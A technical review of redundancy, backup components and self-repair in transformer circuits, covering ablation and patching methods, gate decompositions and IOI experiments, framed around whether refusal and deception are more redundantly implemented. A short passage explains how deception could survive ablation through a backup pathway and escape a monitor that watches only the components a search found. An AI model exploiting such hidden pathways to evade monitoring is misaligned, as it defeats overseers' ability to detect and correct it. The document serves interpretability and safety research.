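# Are safety-relevant behaviours implemented more redundantly than benchmark tasks?

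## Redundancy, backups and self-repair in transformers

A behaviour is redundant in a language model if it survives the loss of some of the model's parts because other parts are enough to produce it. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute, researchers commonly test an explanation by switching off the parts it names. If the behaviour stops, those parts presumably mattered. If it continues, the explanation may have been wrong, or other parts may have been able to produce the behaviour, and the two cases can look alike. Most work on this problem concerns small tasks with one right answer. It is less clear how redundant the behaviours that matter for safety are, namely refusal (declining a harmful request), deception and goal-directed behaviour.

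### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. None of these overwrites the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated the vector as a shared channel, the residual stream, which at any depth is just the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If x is the stream before a layer, the stream after it is

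x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs) + (output of the MLP layer).

After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token. This conversion is linear apart from a normalization step that rescales the stream (LayerNorm or a similar method), so a researcher can calculate how much each component's own output raises or lowers the right token's logit. This is the component's direct effect. A component also has indirect effects, because every later component computes its output from a sum that includes the earlier component's output. Self-repair is possible because removing one component's contribution changes the input to later components, which may then respond differently.

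Transformer layers sometimes partly cancel what the previous layer added instead of steadily building on it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add in seven families of open models. In five of them, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated, −1 means exactly opposite). The residual stream is still a sum of the layers' contributions, but part of what a layer adds may not last beyond the next one.

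### Circuits and benchmark tasks

A component is any part of a transformer that a researcher can switch off separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. It examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The paper's circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John",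 which averages 3.56 in the intact model.

IOI is a benchmark task. It is narrow, has a measurable right answer, and is useful for developing and testing methods that find circuits. Two other benchmark tasks that come up often are induction and factual recall. In induction, the model continues a repeated pattern, so after A B … A it predicts B. In factual recall, the model completes a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" with a fact it learned in training.

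### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative to see how the model behaves without it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is simple but arbitrary, because later components may depend on the output's average value. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name to output, while keeping what is constant, such as the fact that the output is a name. Resample ablation substitutes the same component's output on a different input. All three methods can push the model into internal states that no real input would produce, so some of the measured effect may come from those states rather than from the loss of the component's information.

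Activation patching is similar to ablation but more controlled, and it can be done in two directions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains them with a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the model no longer predicts "Rome", the component was necessary. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt but replaces the component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the model then predicts "Rome", the component was sufficient.

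Noising and denoising the same component can lead to different conclusions about its role. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, noising one changes nothing, because the other still holds its clean value, while denoising either one restores the answer. Whether a component is necessary therefore depends on which other components are still present, and one that looks dispensable in the intact model may turn out to be indispensable after another is removed. A sufficient set is a set of components whose operation (or editing) is enough to produce the effect under study, and there may be more than one such set.

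Wang and colleagues turned these ideas into two tests for a whole circuit. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. A circuit is faithful if F(C), the score with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, is close to F(M). Their IOI circuit reached 87% of the model's score. But suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit but has missed half of the mechanism. So a circuit should also be complete, meaning that for every subset K of its components, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). In the example, let K be the whole circuit that the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, so it scores nothing, but the model can still do the task with the second circuit. This difference in scores shows that the researcher's circuit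 is incomplete. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit already have about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers check a sample.

### Self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the part of the loss offset by changes in later components. They measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families and found that it was widespread but incomplete, and that it varied greatly from token to token.

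Self-repair can be measured even when the model has no backup components. Some of it comes from normalization. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but warn against treating the figure as precise. Another cause is what they call anti-erasure. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the early component also removes the subtraction. The logit drops by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, though no other component has taken over the early one's role. This is probably not rare, since adjacent layers often cancel each other in ordinary operation.

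### Five things that go by the name of redundancy

Two components may be interchangeable, meaning that they do the same job at the same time, so removing one has little effect but removing both ends the behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for interchangeable parts by penalizing a circuit search for reusing connections it had already chosen. In GPT-2 they found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit got every IOI example right when the rest of the network was zeroed. But when they removed one circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance for a choice between two names, even though more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. The loss of the shared connections may explain the drop, or the rest of the network, which was zeroed in the isolated test, may interfere.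 Either way, a circuit that can do the task by itself will not necessarily preserve the behaviour when the other circuit is removed.

A search may also find several circuits when the model has only one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. They argue that a search picks one of many equivalent subgraphs, partly by chance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative sufficient groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

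A dormant backup, by contrast, does almost nothing until another component fails. Removing either the backup or the primary component alone has little effect, because the other can do the job, but removing both does real damage. Wang and colleagues discovered such heads in the IOI circuit and guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Dropout cannot be the only cause, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later attention layers partly compensated for ablated ones in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda doubt that the IOI backups are a special kind of head. On more general text the same heads sometimes move names without any ablation, which suggests that several heads can respond to one signal and that the earliest usually acts on it first. Whatever the explanation,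 backups make circuits harder to identify, because a circuit can explain the intact model but become incomplete under the intervention used to test it, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

Not every behaviour has a backup of this sort. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit they had found for animacy (roughly, whether a thing is alive) and searched again in what remained. The second search recovered almost nothing in any of the four models. They note that this rules out a compact backup but not a large, diffuse one.

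In a distributed implementation, many small contributions add up to produce a behaviour. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024, *Summing Up The Facts*) found that factual recall works this way. When a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, some heads raise the logits of the Colosseum's attributes (Rome, Italy) whatever the question is, others raise the logits of country names whatever the landmark is, and a mixed type does both. MLP layers also contribute. "Italy" wins because all of these support it, though most of them could not produce the answer alone. Removing one contribution lowers the total by that amount, because no other part replaces it. A coarse measure can hide this loss. If eight heads each add 0.5 to a logit difference of 4, removing one leaves 3.5 and the answer is still right, so the behaviour will seem robust to ablation if the experimenter records only whether answers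 are right or wrong.

A component that looks like a backup is sometimes part of a circuit for other inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate indirect object identification (IOI) circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first in the sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a different split in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where both word orders shared a cluster and passive sentences were separate. Removing one pathway should break the behaviour on some prompts and leave it intact on others, so it would appear to partly survive in an average over all prompts. Removing all the pathways breaks it on every prompt. To avoid mistaking these pathways for backups, researchers can score each type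 of prompt separately and check, as Makou and colleagues did, that circuits which look different compute different things.

A component is entangled with general ability when it serves many behaviours at once. Entanglement is close to the opposite of redundancy, but the two get confused because they interfere with the same experiments. Removing an entangled component damages both the target behaviour and unrelated abilities, and removing the whole circuit damages the model so broadly that the loss of the target is not informative. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. With one standard extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With another method, the difference was 5.4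 points. Circuits built from single neurons were far more specific, but they varied so much between examples that only about 4% of a typical example's neurons belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples. Preliminary tests did no better with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active and often interpretable parts. However, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports capabilities that are located in particular attention heads and can be selectively removed by ablating those heads.

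### Localizing a behaviour and removing it

A behaviour can be easy to switch off at one point and still have many sources upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Switching off the neuron removes the answer. It would do the same if ten heads could each supply the copy of "Nobel", so the result doesn't show how many sources feed the neuron. Those sources also remain intact, so any other path from them to the output could restore the answer. This matters particularly for refusal, because much of the research on it concerns a refusal direction. This is a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ, and which can be used to raise or lower refusal.

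Conversely, a good place to change a behaviour need not be where the model produces it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a form of denoising to locate 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then overwrote them by editing the weights at various layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and knowing where the fact had been located added 0.1 percentage points. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested four ways of locating a capability before removing it, and none beat untargeted edits. In one of the four, edits to features chosen for their connection to a topic did resist attempts to restore the lost knowledge, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features. Those random controls were incomplete, so this comparison is inconclusive.

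*From Latents to Wires* (2026) distinguishes a subgraph that explains a behaviour from a cut that removes it, and notes that behaviour which developers suppress by further training often survives in the model. To claim that a behaviour has been removed, researchers therefore need some reason to think that nothing else can produce it, as well as a circuit that explains it well and evidence that the model no longer shows it.

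### The question

To compare redundancy, a researcher could apply the same search to a benchmark task and a safety-relevant behaviour in the same model, then ablate the components found in each case. The researcher would measure how much of each behaviour remains, and how many more components must be ablated to stop it while leaving the model's general ability intact. The safety-relevant behaviour is more redundant in the sense that matters here if it regularly survives more ablation because other components can replace the missing ones. A behaviour may be just as hard to remove because it is the sum of many small contributions, or because different prompts use different pathways, but the remedy is different in those cases.

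One reason to suspect a difference is that benchmark tasks are narrow by design. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the IOI score compares two names, so it doesn't measure how the model arrives at a name in the first place. Refusal has no single right token and covers all kinds of requests, so search methods that work on narrow tasks have had little testing on behaviours this broad. However, breadth alone does not imply backups, since a broad behaviour could still depend on a single bottleneck.

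A developer could wrongly conclude that they have removed deception from a model. They might use a method that works on IOI to find the components behind deception, ablate them, and see the deception stop on the test prompts, even though a backup or second pathway remains that other prompts or further training could activate. A monitor that watches only the components the search found would also miss deception produced by the remaining pathway.

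## Theory: why one-at-a-time and pairwise searches miss backups

Most methods for finding a circuit alter one component at a time and measure how much the output changes. This works for components that matter by themselves. But a backup matters only once something else has failed, so a search has to remove the right combination of components to find it.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) breaks circuits down into three kinds of gate. In each, several components (the senders) feed a later one (the receiver). The receiver of an AND gate works only if every sender is intact. The receiver of an OR gate works if at least one sender is intact, so the senders are interchangeable components. In an ADDER gate, the senders' contributions add up, so each loss weakens the receiver a little more. An ADDER gate is therefore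 a small distributed implementation.

Noising one sender turns off an AND gate and weakens an ADDER gate, but it misses OR gates because their other senders keep them on. Denoising one sender turns on an OR gate and partly restores an ADDER gate, but it misses AND gates because they stay off until all their senders are restored.

Most circuit searches deliberately use noising. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour contains every sender of each AND and ADDER gate but only one sender of each OR gate, so a search for a small, faithful circuit will discard backups by design. The smallest circuit whose removal stops the behaviour instead contains every sender of each OR and ADDER gate but only one sender of each AND gate.

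The order in which a greedy search tests OR senders determines which ones it discards. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Chen and colleagues use as their example, goes through the model's connections one at a time, starting at the output. It replaces each connection's value with the corrupted one and makes the replacement permanent if the output changes by less than a set threshold. Suppose it reaches an OR gate with two senders. Removing the first changes nothing because the second still works, so the search discards the first. Removing the second then stops the gate, so the search keeps it. With more senders, the search still keeps only the one it tests last.

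Denoising finds all of an OR gate's senders, provided that the search tests each one against the same corrupted run. If it left each restored sender in place, the first would switch the gate on and the rest would seem to add nothing. Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search, which at most doubles the computation, and compare the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The combined list contains the whole OR gate, but the labels are less reliable. Greedy noising keeps one OR sender, and because denoising also finds it, the rule would label it ADDER. The rule also mislabels ADDER connections when one search returns many more connections than the other, so Chen and colleagues keep the two lists about the same length.

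They tested the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by ablating one or both of two connections into the same receiver. The table shows the remaining effect on the output as KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

| Connections left intact | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
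| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Part of this pattern follows from how they sorted the connections. Two other results depend less on that sorting. First, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions. Second, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing the noising circuit. With a gradient-based search limited to 200 connections, the model still got 68% of IOI prompts right after losing the noising circuit, but only 46% after losing the combined one. Removing the denoising circuit alone gave 49%, so denoising accounts for most of the difference. Combining the two did not make the circuits significantly more faithful, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper. The theory predicts this for searches that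 already keep one sender from each OR gate.

The gate account does not cover every backup. Denoising restores a component's activation from the clean run, so it works when each sender already contributes in that run. If a backup outputs zero until the primary component fails, the clean run contains only that zero, and pasting it into the corrupted run restores nothing. Chen and colleagues also note that there may be other gates, such as XOR (one sender but not both), which cannot be identified by comparing the two lists.

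### A worked example: any one of three heads

Suppose that any one of three heads is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing one or two of them costs 0, and removing all three costs 1. Write L(1,2) for the cost of removing heads 1 and 2 together. The interaction of a pair is the part of the joint cost that the two separate costs do not explain:

I(1,2) = L(1,2) − L(1) − L(2).

The interaction of three heads is what is left after subtracting the single and pairwise terms:

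I(1,2,3) = L(1,2,3) − L(1,2) − L(1,3) − L(2,3) + L(1) + L(2) + L(3).

In the example this is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1, and every lower term is 0. The results are quite different for three heads in an ADDER gate, where each head supplies a third of the behaviour, and for three heads in an AND gate.

| | OR | ADDER | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing one head | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Cost of removing two | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
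| Cost of removing three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each single term | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each pairwise term | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Three-way term | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating each of the three OR heads alone has zero effect, as it would if the heads did nothing. Ablating them in pairs also has zero effect for all three pairs. A greedy search drops the first two heads it tests and keeps the last, so the head it keeps depends on the search order. In every case, the result is a one-head circuit that performs the task perfectly in isolation.

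Removing that one head from the full model does not hurt performance, which shows that the circuit is incomplete but not which heads it is missing. Chen and colleagues prefer this whole-circuit test to the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, which is unstable when researchers sample only a few subsets. For ACDC circuits, five sampled subsets gave an average incompleteness of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6.

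Running the greedy search in many random orders would find all three heads after 5.5 runs on average. But a researcher might mistake the disagreement between runs for noise, unless they also ablate all the heads that survived in different runs together. A more direct approach is to remove the surviving head and search again. With head 3 removed, the search keeps head 1 or head 2, and with that one removed too, it keeps the last. Three rounds recover the whole gate, and the second search in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* follows this reasoning. In a real model, though, each removal may also damage something the other branches need.

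Trying every combination avoids the dependence on order, but the time required grows quickly with the number of heads in each combination. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues report that ablating each head once, over 48 prompts, took 2.9 seconds on a single GPU. At that rate, all the pairs would take about three and a half minutes and all the triples just under three hours, so searching the triples is feasible. Searching for four interchangeable heads would mean testing 17 million sets, which would take four days. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and one pass over them took 180 seconds, so its triples alone would take about a year. These estimates exclude MLP layers, single neurons and connections.

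### The general decomposition

The interaction terms are a case of the Möbius transform, a standard tool of combinatorics. For any set T of components,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) L(A), summing over all subsets A of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T and L of the empty set is 0. Adding the terms back up gives the cost of removing any set M:

L(M) = Σ I(T), summing over all non-empty subsets T of M.

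The number of components in T is the order of the interaction. If any one of n components is enough to produce a behaviour, every term below order n is zero. So a search that stops at pairs can find a perfect backup for one component, but not a group of three or more interchangeable ones. Real backups are rarely perfect, however. If removing two of the three heads reduced the behaviour by even 0.1, the pairwise term would be 0.1 instead of 0, and a careful pairwise search could detect it.

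### Interactions hidden in activation patching

Noising and denoising give different answers whenever a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between the two is itself an interaction. It takes four runs to measure for one head: everything clean, everything corrupted, only the head corrupted, and only the head clean. Then

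noising effect = Y(all clean) − Y(only the head corrupted),

denoising effect = Y(only the head clean) − Y(all corrupted),

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect,

where Y is the score on the task. Each head in the three-head example has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so its interaction is −1. The negative sign means that the head adds less when the rest of the model is working. Four runs can thus reveal that a head is redundant without any search over combinations, but they cannot identify the components that make it so.

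In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the interactions were large enough to change the heads' ranking. The name mover that ranked 1st by denoising, with an effect of 2.58, ranked 12th by noising, with an effect of 0.29. Of the eight backup heads Wang and colleagues had documented, the four that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

Three of these four heads turned out not to back up the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers as a group, the effect of ablating each of the three changed by at most 0.02. Another documented backup had almost no interaction by the four-run measure (−0.07), yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were ablated. The four-run measure combines a head's interactions with everything else in the model, so finding out whether a head backs up a particular component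 still requires ablating that component.

Interactions can also work against a behaviour. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Together, the heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but shift the output towards the wrong name when it is ablated. This combined effect could hide the contribution of a weak backup among them.

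How much interaction a researcher measures depends on the prompts. If the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.92). If it uses names that do not repeat, the correlation falls to 0.51, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The amount of interaction also depends on the model. Some tests of circuit-finding methods use small transformers that the tool Tracr compiles from hand-written programs, because their true circuits are known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in one such collection, InterpBench, so a method can do well on those programs even if it cannot find backups.

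### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid searching over combinations by starting from a set S that the analyst already believes to be the primary part of the circuit. They remove S and look for components whose importance has grown. Let z₀ be the intact model's logits and z(S) the logits after removing S. For a candidate component u,

δ(u) = z₀ − z(u) is the effect of removing u from the intact model, and

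δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u) is the effect of removing u once S has gone.

The conditional co-ablation score is the growth in the size of this effect:

comp(u, S) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

Here E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. Changing every logit by the same amount doesn't affect the probabilities, so it counts as zero. The score can be computed without a right answer, so it could be usable for behaviours such as refusal that have no single correct token. It requires only two ablation runs per candidate, plus two shared reference runs.

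Their first proposition is that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to separate a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof constructs a model in which they do fail. Let w be the change in the logits that produces the behaviour, and let the model's output be

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w,

where q is 1 if S is present and 0 if not, and b is the same for the backup. An irrelevant component n is also active but does not appear in the formula. While S is present the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup changes nothing, and neither does removing n. The slope of the output with respect to each is zero, and both have the same activation. Any score that uses only these three facts must therefore rate them equally. Once S is gone the bracket equals b, and removing the backup destroys the behaviour while removing n still does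 nothing.

This result shows only that such a model can exist, and trained models may not resemble it. It also covers only measurements of one component at a time, so relations between components in the intact model may still reveal a backup. In GPT-2 small, checking which heads tend to be active together with the name movers identified the documented backups nearly as well as co-ablation did.

The second proposition connects the score to the interaction terms. If I(T) now stands for the interaction in the logits,

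δ(u | S) = Σ I(R and u), summing over all subsets R of S, including the empty one.

The effect of removing u after S is the effect of removing both u and S minus the effect of removing S alone. Every interaction that does not involve u appears in both of these effects and cancels, leaving u's own effect plus its interactions of every order with members of S. In the three-head example, let S be heads 1 and 2. For head 3 the sum is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so one comparison picks up the three-way term that a pairwise search misses. But because the score uses only the total, positive and negative interactions can cancel, and a strongly interacting component may still score near zero.

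Gong and colleagues also tested a version of the score that uses only the pairwise terms between each candidate and S. On the IOI circuit, the only one where researchers have documented the backups, this version recovered them almost as well as the full score, so the higher-order terms added little. Larger groups of interchangeable heads remain a real possibility, but this circuit provides little evidence for them.

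The method's main limitation is that the analyst has to supply S. If S in the example contains only head 1, then head 2 scores 0 because head 3 is still working, and head 3 scores 0 because head 2 is. The analyst would already need to know two of the three heads, and ablating heads singly or in pairs would not have identified any of them. An incomplete S works better in the IOI circuit, where the backups respond more strongly the more name movers are missing, and one of the three name movers was enough to find them. A wrong S is worse than an incomplete one. When S was a set of unrelated heads whose removal did similar damage to the model, the method ranked the backups slightly below chance on average. Gong and colleagues treat finding S as a separate problem, which may well be the harder one for a behaviour without a documented circuit.

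### Gradient-based scores

Even one run per component is slow in a large model, so many searches estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, which scores every component from one forward and one backward pass. But the slope describes small changes around the intact model, where an OR gate's output is flat. Chen and colleagues built a toy OR gate from two heads, with output 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the number of working heads and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With both heads working, x is 2 and the slope is zero, so both heads score zero, whereas a greedy search would have kept one of them.

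A slope can also be near zero because two effects cancel, as when anti-erasure in a later layer offsets a head's direct effect. AtP*, a corrected form of attribution patching, handles this with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's own contribution, and combines the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that causes the cancellation makes the head's direct effect visible again. AtP* also has a separate correction for saturated attention. Gong and colleagues mention GIM, an interaction-aware form of backpropagation that Edin and colleagues proposed in 2025, as another remedy for the distortions that self-repair causes in attribution.

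GradDrop cannot help with the toy OR gate, because nothing cancels there and the slope is zero. It does help to compute the gradient score with S present and again with S removed, then take the difference. On the IOI circuit, this made AtP* almost as good as co-ablation at finding backups. Comparing the two states therefore seems to matter more than the choice between gradients and ablation.

Other gradient measures overrate redundant components instead of missing them. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient on their weights and by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversing (a correlation of 0.72) and poorly for sorting (0.27). In the sorting models, the components that gradients overrated were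 mostly in the early layers. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average loss from removing a single component. The additive prediction is the sum of the losses from all the components removed. The ten sorting models had 35 overrated heads in total, or three to four per model, so the sum is probably nearer 11 points and the joint loss about four times that. This is still a clear non-additive interaction, but it may not all come from backups. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right, so several small errors that simply add up inside the model can make many sequences wrong at once.

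### A measured third-order case

Few experiments measure interactions among more than two components. One that does is *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. The components were SAE features, about half of which had labels linking them to a biological process such as cell division. The study traced the downstream effects of 4,065 features one at a time, but it tested three-way interactions in only eight triplets of labelled features. Each triplet had one feature from an early layer, one from a middle layer and one from a later layer, and the study ablated them in all seven combinations on 200 cells per condition.

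The redundancy ratio is the size of the joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects, so a ratio of 1 means that the effects add. An earlier study of 20 pairs had found a median ratio of 0.74. For triplets from the same biological process, the ratio was 0.59. Synergy, a joint effect larger than the sum, occurred in only 7 of 5,000 measurements on later features. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are involved.

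This kind of redundancy differs from the three-head example, where the separate effects are all zero and the joint effect is 1, which this formula would count as extreme synergy. A ratio below 1 means each feature matters alone but their effects overlap. Three heads in an AND gate would also give a ratio below 1 (1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triples), as would features in series, where removing an early one cuts off the later ones' input. The near-absence of synergy is therefore evidence against dormant backups among these particular features.

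On these rough averages, the pairwise overlaps are also more than enough to explain the fall from 0.74 to 0.59, without any extra redundancy at the third order. Suppose that each of three features has an effect of 1 and each pair has a joint effect of 1.48. Each pairwise interaction is then −0.52. With no three-way term, the joint effect of all three would be 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48, which is lower than the measured 0.59.

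## Ablation experiments on benchmark tasks

Benchmark tasks differ widely in how well they withstand ablation. GPT-2 small keeps most of its preference for the right name after it loses the three heads that normally copy that name to the output. By contrast, four models stop distinguishing people from inanimate causes when researchers cut twenty connections. Some of the apparent robustness comes from components that stop suppressing an answer, which isn't redundancy because no component has taken over the function of the removed parts.

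### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in 2022. They reported that GPT-2 small still performed the task surprisingly well without its three name movers, and they documented eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues measured the same heads again in 2026. On their prompts, the intact model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing the name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

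The backups already contribute 0.57 before the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight backups mattered hardly more after the removal than before it, so the other five presumably account for most of the rise.

To test whether the backups' rising contribution keeps the behaviour going, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs in the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to respond. Freezing should have undone the whole rise of 1.11 in the backups' direct contribution, so other components probably compensated for about half of that loss.

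They then tested whether co-ablation could find the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. Co-ablation ranks heads by how much more they matter once the name movers are removed. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941. The best standard score computed on the intact model reached 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. Co-ablation was less accurate at the top of its ranking. Its average precision, which penalizes false positives near the top, was 0.557 (against 0.098 for the intact-model score), so the first eight heads would include some that nobody had documented as backups.

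Some of those extra heads may be real backups. Freezing the top eight from the co-ablation ranking lowered the margin by 0.90 logits, more than freezing the eight documented backups did. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though this varied widely between runs. Even with the name movers removed and the top eight frozen, the margin would be about 1.4, more than half its original value. GPT-2 small therefore has other ways of favouring the right name besides the name movers and the heads that most visibly replace them.

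Another test removes the name movers from both the full model and the circuit alone. The difference between the two drops in margin is the circuit's incompleteness.

| Heads in the circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit, without backups | 0.47 |
| Primary circuit and eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit and co-ablation's top eight | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit and the eight heads with the largest effects after removal | 0.18 |

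A circuit can do well on this score by matching the model's response to damage without containing the heads responsible for that response. The last row has the best score, even though it uses a cruder selection that ignores whether a head already mattered in the intact model. Freezing the eight selected heads caused a loss of only 0.03 logits, so they contributed almost nothing to the repair.

Gong and colleagues also removed the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest, along with the name movers, to test whether this had the same effect as removing the documented backups. The two margins differed by 0.99 logits, not much less than the 1.24 for random heads. The probabilities over the whole vocabulary matched more closely (a KL divergence of 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads). Co-ablation is good at finding the documented backups, but removing its top eight heads does not reproduce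 the effect of removing those backups.

These experiments concern the last step of the circuit. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, examined earlier steps as well. They chose ten IOI heads and ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of them switched on or off. For each pair of heads i and j, and each set C of other heads left on, they calculated

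Δ = L(C and i) + L(C and j) − L(C and both) − L(C),

where L is the negative of the logit difference, so lower is better. Δ is positive if the heads help more together than separately, as in an AND gate, and negative if either can do the other's job, as in an OR gate. A pair's synergy is the largest positive value in any setting C, and its redundancy is the size of the largest negative one, so one pair can score on both. (Synergy here refers to switching heads on. In the Geneformer study it referred to the effect of removing features, which reverses the sign for a pair of components.)

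| Pair of heads | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.27 | 0.00 |
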